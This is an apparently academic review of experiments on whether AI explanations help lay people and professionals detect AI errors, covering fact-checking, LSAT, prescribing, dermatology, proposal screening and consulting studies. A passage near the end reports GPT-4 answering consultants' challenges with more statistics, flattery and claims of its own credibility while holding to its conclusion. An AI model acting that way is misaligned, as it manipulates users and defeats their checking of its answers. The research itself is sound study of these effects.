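People may ignore sources less often if they don't have to leave the page to read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence next to the answer in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. A language model judged eight claims true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong on half of them. Participants could open two documents that each verdict relied on, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The thesis on varied explanations also includes this experiment.

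Warren and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. One saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and the third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
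| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the differences between the groups in how often they used verdicts could easily be due to chance. Participants who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, though only three of all 208 participants opened none. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably better or worse at spotting wrong verdicts.

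Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the verdicts successfully. This is plausible, and participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. The results are also hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues, whose participants had to commit to an answer. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to do more research if they were unsure, which counted as rejecting the verdict even if they did not know what was wrong with it.

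The pilot sessions suggest a simpler reason why explanations made so little difference. People who can read the evidence and have time to do so may not need the machine's reasons, though they then save little work by using the machine. In the original version of the task, participants had unlimited time and had to decide for themselves whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the machine. Warren and colleagues then added the time limit and changed the question so that people would pay attention to the verdict and its explanation.

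A person checking an answer needs to know whether the evidence is any good. Warren and colleagues removed the source names so that participants would not judge the documents by reputation, and told them to treat all of the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants found this unsatisfying and tried to work out the sources from the documents' format and language. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, although they could not check where the numbers came from.

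## Experiments with lay participants: do explanations help them catch errors?

Warren and colleagues' participants could read the documents behind each verdict, but in most experiments on explanations, people see only the case, the machine's answer and the explanation for it. The participants usually have no professional training in the task, and researchers recruit many of them online.

### A machine no better than its users

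Explanations seemed to help in many early experiments. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in nearly all the earlier work they examined. In such cases, people can become more accurate just by following the AI more often.

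Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some online workers judged whether each of 50 reviews, either all of beer or all of books, was mostly positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people without the AI's help scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

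The main experiments had about 100 people per group. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups saw explanations as well, either highlighted words for the reviews or short written arguments for the LSAT. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. The overall result was the same for the book reviews and LSAT questions. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

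The book reviews were an exception, because highlights raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5 points. Most people could spot those mistakes without help. Participants also got feedback after every answer, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors.

The AI's confidence scores alone could warn people about most of its mistakes, since seven of the eight in each set of reviews were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this by designing "adaptive" explanations, which highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so people who doubted its answers in general also rejected correct ones.

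Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. For the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, some of them with doctors. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly

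g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Here g is the difference in standard deviations, so if scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.1 means a difference of one point. Whether the machine explained its answers made no significant difference.

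Which partner was stronger mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine.

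Their finding on explanations is indirect, because it compares experiments that also differ in other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) uses direct comparisons between people who saw an AI's advice with explanations and people who saw it without them. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by a g of 0.09, or about one percentage point in the example above. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in the most rigorous ones, where it could easily be due to chance. Much of the small average benefit may therefore come from weak studies. Haag found no reliable difference between explanations that gave feature scores, similar cases or counterfactuals.

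A newer analysis seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and had included 420 papers by late October. Human–AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002).

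However, as in the early experiments, people may simply have followed a better machine more often. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the comparison exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways.

Most experiments are short, so they may miss benefits that take time to appear, such as learning where a machine is weak. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, calls for research on how people learn when they work with AI.

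### More persuasive rationales

Language models can write reasons that are much more fluent than highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons help, and whether it matters how persuasive they are. Half of the 320 participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course.

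Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Its predictions were right for roughly 67% to 69% of the students and 72% to 76% of the census cases. One group saw only the prediction. The other three groups also saw a rationale that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

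Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive rationales to reduce it. But people followed the predictions more often with a neutral rationale than without one (p = 0.03). The increase was smaller and less certain for the persuasive style, and smaller still for the extreme one, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

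All groups followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but rationales weakened this distinction. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but it helps explain why accuracy barely moved. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, their accuracy rises by only

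0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points,

which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

When participants saw only the AI's prediction, about 30% of them were more accurate than the AI. With a neutral rationale, 31% were, and with the two persuasive styles, 23% and 24% were, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants also took longest to decide after reading an extremely persuasive rationale, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

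Newer models might give different results, though Marusich and colleagues do not expect the pattern to change much. They generated rationales with more recent models and found the texts broadly similar. The task is probably a more important limit, because nobody can establish from a dozen facts about a student whether he passed. Even a much better model could offer only plausible reasons, not proof.

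### Two assessments from one model

Another idea is to show people the separate judgments behind an answer. A multi-modal system combines different kinds of input, such as photographs and text, and a user might want to know whether they support the same answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also saw the two separate assessments, and half of each group saw written explanations.

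Explanations slightly raised the share of correct decisions because people followed the machine's correct verdicts more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. Explanations did not help people override wrong verdicts.

Splitting the advice made people worse at catching errors. Participants who saw the separate assessments followed more right verdicts (74.7%, compared with 69.8%) but overrode fewer wrong ones (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Almost all of the change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed:

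| | Followed right verdicts | Overrode wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed but were hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed and were visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed but were hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments disagreed and were visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the verdict was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement may well be informative outside the experiment, which would make relying on it more sensible. But both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors.

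Visible disagreement had almost no effect, although it could have served as a warning. The screen did not explain what the disagreement meant, and participants got no feedback to learn from.

People who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. Both groups would have scored about 75% by accepting every verdict. Their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, measured using signal detection theory, was low and barely differed (0.38 and 0.31).

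### A task on which explanations went with more corrections

The best evidence on the other side is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). University students worked on either ten LSAT questions or ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. In both tasks, the AI was right on six items and wrong on four. For the LSAT, 80 students in four groups saw ChatGPT-5's answers with different kinds of support.

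| Support on the LSAT questions | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To count as correcting an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and choose the right one. Students who read the model's rationale did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and they were the only group to score above the AI's 60%.

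The accuracy result is statistically strong, but the result on corrections is less secure. Each group had 20 students with four wrong answers each, so the correction rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 38 and 22 corrections out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake.

On the puzzles, with 100 other students, written rationales seemed to have the opposite effect. Students who saw a rationale corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

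One likely reason is that an LSAT question and its rationale are both in words. A reader can check each step of the argument against the question, which contains all the information she needs. A visual puzzle also has a definite answer, but she has to translate the written rationale into shapes before she can check it. Similarly, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a drawn route through a maze reduced overreliance, but the same route described in words did not.

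Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but their explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the type of question cannot fully account for the difference in results. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and a researcher had written a logical supporting argument for each wrong option. When a model makes a mistake, the gap in its reasoning may be easier to see. Cohen and colleagues reused these explanations as their expert rationales, and students corrected fewer errors with them than with the model's own explanations.

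The quality of the rationales may also have differed between the two tasks. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the puzzle rationales. It had trouble counting the shapes, so the researchers sometimes had to tell it how many there were. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the task's effect from the model's. A fairer comparison would use one model for both tasks and check in advance whether its wrong rationales contain a mistake a reader could find.

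### Probabilities, highlights and warnings

Besides explaining a machine's answer, another way to help people check it is to show the probability the machine assigns to each possible answer. On LSAT questions, when participants saw these probabilities, they corrected wrong answers more often than when they saw only the machine's answer (35.0% compared with 27.5%), but they accepted right answers less often (55.0% compared with 62.5%), so accuracy hardly changed.

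Probabilities help only if they tend to be lower when the machine is wrong, and ChatGPT-5 often gave high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers. On the puzzles, a different model spread its probabilities more widely. Students who saw them had the highest accuracy of any group, at 60.5%, though their lead could be due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how the puzzle results would have changed if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's first choice was well ahead of its second, and had kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%. The share of the AI's right answers that were accepted would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, while the share of its wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The gain would have come entirely from stopping students from rejecting right answers. Because these results were calculated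 from existing answers, the policy still needs a test with new people.

Another aid highlights the most uncertain words in a language model's answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this with a permanent disclaimer and with advice that left out the direct answer, so that people had to work it out from the rest. Participants answered LSAT questions and made numerical estimates. Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer both reduced overreliance and took people more time, but neither improved appropriate reliance overall. This suggests that people also became more reluctant to accept correct advice.

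The disclaimer worked best. It improved appropriate reliance on the LSAT questions without noticeably slowing people down, but it did not improve appropriate reliance on the estimates. In both tasks, people's confidence tended to rise more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, however, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies on false answers from AI advisers and conclude that general warnings, such as disclaimers, have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. In another, interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

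Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in giving people sources and telling them where a system tends to fail. In a study of three kinds of task, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately. This makes sense, because such descriptions can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while a general warning applies equally to both.

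### Questions before the answer

Many assistants now ask clarifying questions before they make a recommendation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect people's ability to check the recommendation. The 180 participants considered six everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or finding an apartment, each with firm requirements. They saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one, for example by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the limit was one. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

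Those who answered questions accepted 76% of the sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They spent less time reading the recommendations (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and were more satisfied with the assistant, although they did not report trusting it more.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the questions led to recommendations that suited people better. The assistant had to pick the other group's preferences at random, so that group had more reason to ask for changes. Comparing only the people who answered questions avoids this problem. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just said she wants to install the lock herself may assume that the assistant has dealt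 with the rest of the installation, including the deadline.

After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the specific problem, 90% where they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. These figures depend on people's recollections, but they suggest that vague doubt rarely leads to a correction, which may be one reason general warnings have so little effect.

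### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who answers first has her own view to compare with the machine's. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

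In 206 cases, the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, students had the right answer 64.8% of the time after seeing its answer and 62.0% after seeing its explanation. When the AI was wrong, students had the right answer 33.7% of the time at both points. The explanations made people more confident but did not clearly help them use right advice or reject wrong advice.

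Students switched to the AI's answer 35.9% of the time when they were most confident in their own first answer, and 81.8% of the time when they were least confident. This reluctance to switch when confident can preserve wrong first answers as well as right ones. Because every student answered before seeing the AI's advice, we cannot tell from the experiment whether answering first made them better at checking. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier evidence that "cognitive forcing", which requires people to put in more effort to accept advice, reduces overreliance.

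### Overriding for reasons of fairness

A person can have good reasons to reject an accurate prediction, though the experiments so far treat doing so as a mistake. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit.

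If the AI is right that a borrower will probably default, such an override by the loan officer is classed as underreliance in the usual table of outcomes. But she may have decided that it is wrong to reject someone because of race or sex, whatever the effect on profit. An experimenter who records only whether the loan was repaid cannot distinguish this decision from a failed check. An unfair prediction can also be inaccurate, and overriding it would then be both fairer and more profitable.

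People do not always want to know about such unfairness. When their bonus depended on loans being repaid, Chan's participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which suggests that people were avoiding an uncomfortable choice between money and fairness. Staff whose pay depends on repayment may therefore ignore explanations that would expose discrimination.

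*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an earlier experiment on small loans, in which explanations led people to accept a model's biased decisions whether or not they noticed the unfairness.

Chan also found that people avoid explanations for a reason unrelated to fairness. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations because they failed to think through how they would act on each possible one. They did so even when the explanations complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

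## Experiments with trained people: medicine, innovation screening and consulting

A doctor may know enough to recognise a bad reason for a machine's recommendation, which is an advantage over the online workers who took part in most of these experiments. Researchers have tested how much this knowledge helps medical students, primary care physicians, people who screen funding proposals, and management consultants.

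### Fifteen prescriptions

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 prescribing questions each, for 3,855 decisions in total. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs, only one of which was correct. One question described a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack and needed a drug to lower his blood fats. Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students had scored 61.7% on a set of similar questions without help.

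Half of the students saw a written rationale with each recommendation. Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the final percentage a student assigned to the correct drug.

| | Bare recommendation | With rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The AI was right in about 73% of the decisions, so the average effect of a rationale was

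0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points.

Suppose these percentages were shares of correct prescriptions. In 1,000 cases, rationales would add about 46 correct prescriptions where the AI was right. In the 270 cases where it was wrong, the student would prescribe the right drug 25 times instead of 39. The average would rise because the AI is usually right, but the student would catch fewer of its mistakes, which matters to a hospital that relies on her to catch them.

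Most of the harm came from the wrong recommendations themselves rather than the rationales. Among students whose first choice was correct, only 35.7% ended up choosing the correct drug after seeing a wrong recommendation without a rationale, compared with 21.3% after seeing one with a rationale. When a student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, a rationale raised the share who ended up choosing the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4%.

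### The break-even point

If p is the AI's accuracy and the two effects stay constant, rationales raise average accuracy when

p × 6.3 > (1 − p) × 4.9,

which means that p must exceed 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. Almost any system that a hospital would consider buying meets this condition. The estimate is rough, because the ends of the paper's confidence intervals give break-even points from about 19% to 62%.

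For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same formula gives an average gain of 5.7 points. Rationales therefore look more useful as the machine improves, even though they still cause a 4.9-point loss whenever it is wrong. But the effects probably would not stay constant, because people may check a better machine less carefully.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. At the AI's actual accuracy, the benefit disappears if following a wrong recommendation does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If it does ten times as much harm, the AI must be right about 89% of the time for rationales to be worthwhile.

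### Why the students followed wrong advice

In their theoretical model, Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model writes equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers, so readers cannot use the quality of the reasons to tell whether an answer is right. This assumption may be too strong. Sometimes a language model can only defend a wrong answer with a bad argument, as with the contradictory explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

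Their measure of overreliance can also misclassify students who check the AI successfully. They calculate from each student's change of mind how accurate she must have believed the AI to be, and they count any figure above 73% as overreliance. With rationales, the average was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. But a student who checks a rationale against what she knows and finds that it proves the answer should become almost certain, and the measure would count that as overreliance. The 79.2% for wrong recommendations is better evidence of overreliance.

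Some students saw the AI's two preferred drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single drug. Khanna and colleagues expected this to protect students from misleading rationales, but conclude that it did the opposite. When the AI was wrong, students did 6.6 points worse with a rationale if they saw probabilities, and 3.1 points worse if they didn't. Given the paper's standard errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better overall when the AI was wrong. Even with a rationale, they put 11.6% on the correct drug, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single drug and no rationale. This may be because the second drug listed was sometimes correct.

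### Who gained and who lost

Khanna and colleagues also grouped the students by their accuracy and confidence before they saw the AI's advice. The table shows how rationales changed each group's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Before the advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 |
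| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 |

The first group gained 9.9 points on average, while the last lost 0.7, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. The paper calls these groups "overconfident novices" and "humble experts", though the experts are just students who scored above the median. Their larger loss when the AI was wrong is more credible, and it makes sense because students who tend to be right but are unsure of themselves may give up a correct answer when the AI disagrees.

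Among students who were unsure of their answers, rationales helped some and harmed others, so a program could not tell who needed an explanation by asking students how confident they felt.

### The value of explaining less often

Khanna and colleagues estimate what different policies on explanations would be worth worldwide. They multiply the average gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and by $11,000 per error, and they report $1.82 billion a year for explaining every recommendation. Their formula actually gives a hundred times as much:

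0.033 × 500 million × $11,000 ≈ $182 billion.

A different mistake affects their advice to regulators. They report that explaining recommendations only to less accurate doctors would gain 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining them to everyone. But 4.7 points is the average gain among those who receive explanations, and only half of the doctors would, so the gain across all doctors is about 2.4 points. Their other selective policy, which explains only recommendations that the AI is confident about, gains 4.4 points in 52% of cases, or about 2.3 points overall. By the paper's own figures, explaining every recommendation to every doctor is the best of the three policies.

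The paper also overstates what a perfect policy could achieve. Explaining recommendations only when they are right would gain 6.3 points in 73% of cases, or 4.6 points overall, not 6.3. Explaining everything therefore achieves about 71% of the possible gain, not the 52% the paper reports.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the dollar figures would mean little, because the estimate equates students' answers to exam questions about drugs with doctors' diagnoses and assigns every error the same cost. A selective policy could still be right where accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one, but the estimate does not account for that difference.

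### Physicians and lay people looking at skin

An experiment on students cannot show what further training would change. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, according to the citation in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

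The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of them correctly. The physicians and medical students had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time on this task.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for a diagnosis made by another model, whether or not that diagnosis was right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

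For lay people, the written explanation increased the effect of both right and wrong predictions:

| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction only | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +13.4 − 4.8 = +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. This is higher than for the medical students, but the AI's accuracy was still well above it.

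Wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, more cautiously describes an effect that fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

However, the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen much. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because they had a photograph but no medical history and could not examine the patient. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well people resist wrong recommendations when they are usually wrong without them. A physician who mistakes Lyme disease for eczema, then adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis of ringworm, has followed a wrong recommendation with no change in her accuracy. Counting how often physicians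 adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been more informative.

The physicians also made limited use of the AI when it was right. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time, while the AI's was correct about 79%. People who rarely adopt a machine's answer lose little when it is wrong, but this could be due to general caution about its recommendations rather than skill at finding its mistakes.

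The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if she was right only when the AI was right. More students than physicians were deferential (p = 0.037), which suggests that training helps. But the measure partly reflects how well people can diagnose a photograph, because a physician who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and then gives a different wrong one still counts as deferential.

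Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 points with the explanation and by 25.8 points with only the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.268). But with the explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without the AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), which is useful if a doctor who feels unsure orders another test.

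### Answering before or after the machine

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. Half of the participants diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The others saw the advice from the start, gave an answer, and then reconsidered that answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, among both lay people and physicians.

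Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though this was not statistically significant. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference is roughly four people.

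It is reasonable to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for doing so. Giving a first diagnosis takes doctors little extra time when they have to examine the case anyway, and it gives the hospital a record of when they changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's.

However, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation does not protect a person from being persuaded by it. Every student in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues answered first, and many still abandoned a correct choice. So did some of the physicians who used CORA.

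### Screening proposals without an answer key

Experts can reasonably disagree about which new venture deserves funding, whereas a prescribing question has a correct answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied funding decisions at MIT Solve, a programme that supports projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and its written rationale.

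In a later version of the study, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations without rationales improved the evaluators' decisions, but those with rationales did not, "despite inducing higher compliance". Rationales also increased wrongful rejections. These errors are serious in a first round because later judges can still reject a weak proposal that gets through, but they never see a good one that was rejected. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve considers letting AI filter out weaker applications automatically in future, while guarding against this error.

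The results in the earlier version seem more favourable to rationales. Lane and colleagues tracked evaluators' mouse clicks as a measure of how closely they examined the advice. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. When the grounds were subjective, though, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to agree with the AI, particularly if they had no rationale.

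The earlier version reports how often evaluators followed or overrode GPT-4, but an override may be a mistake. The later version compares their decisions with the judgment of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, so it can separate good overrides from bad ones. In both versions, rationales increased compliance. In the earlier one, compliance rose by 12 percentage points for subjective criteria, with no significant difference for objective criteria.

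The earlier result also does not show that close examination causes people to override the AI, because Lane and colleagues did not assign evaluators to click more. They raise the possibility that someone who already disagrees with a recommendation may open the rationale to look for a reason to reject it.

Four experts are also a small panel for judging proposals. If all four judged every proposal, and each independently made the right decision 80% of the time, they would split two against two on about 15% of proposals, or seven of the 48, and a majority would be wrong on about one more. These errors would make differences between the groups harder to see. A shared preference would be worse, because if all four experts dislike unusual ideas, the study would count an evaluator who rejects a good but unusual proposal as correct.

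Rationales had similar effects on experts and non-experts, but Lane and colleagues defined experts as people affiliated with MIT Solve, including employees, sponsors and reviewers. A sponsor may know the programme well but have no special ability to judge a health project.

### Consultants who argued with the model

The medical students and evaluators could only read a rationale, but a person using a chatbot can also question it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers.

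When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 tended to produce more statistics in support of it. If they persisted, its replies added apologies and flattery but kept the original conclusion. Further challenges produced a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. Some replies admitted a small error but repeated the recommendation. Asking the model to justify its answers therefore didn't give the consultants an independent check on them.

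In a related experiment, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave consultants a business case designed so that the AI would get it wrong. The consultants had to compare a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve it. Without AI, 84.5% found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. The AI also made the consultants' answers more coherent even when they were wrong, which would make the mistakes harder for a manager to notice.

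Downes (2026) doubts that the task in the study by Randazzo and colleagues had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of the answers GPT-4 defended may have been reasonable. Downes also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. This is a bigger problem, because later models may respond differently when challenged.

The study also had no comparison group whose model answered challenges neutrally. Classifying GPT-4's replies shows how it argued, but not how many consultants gave up a correct objection as a result. The sample size is uncertain too. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, and the figure of 72 may cover only those who tried to check the model's answers.

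A model that withdraws its answers more readily when someone objects would not necessarily be easier to check. Suppose it withdraws 90% of its wrong answers, but also 80% of its right ones. If an answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, its withdrawal raises the chance that it was wrong to only 53%. The person learns very little from the model's response, so she still has to look at the evidence.

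The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which for these consultants would mean going back to the spreadsheet and interviews. They also suggest having other language models criticise the answer, which could help, although different models often make the same mistakes.

### What expertise protects against

Expertise helps most when it lets a person work out the answer herself. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones on mammograms with wrong suggestions, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

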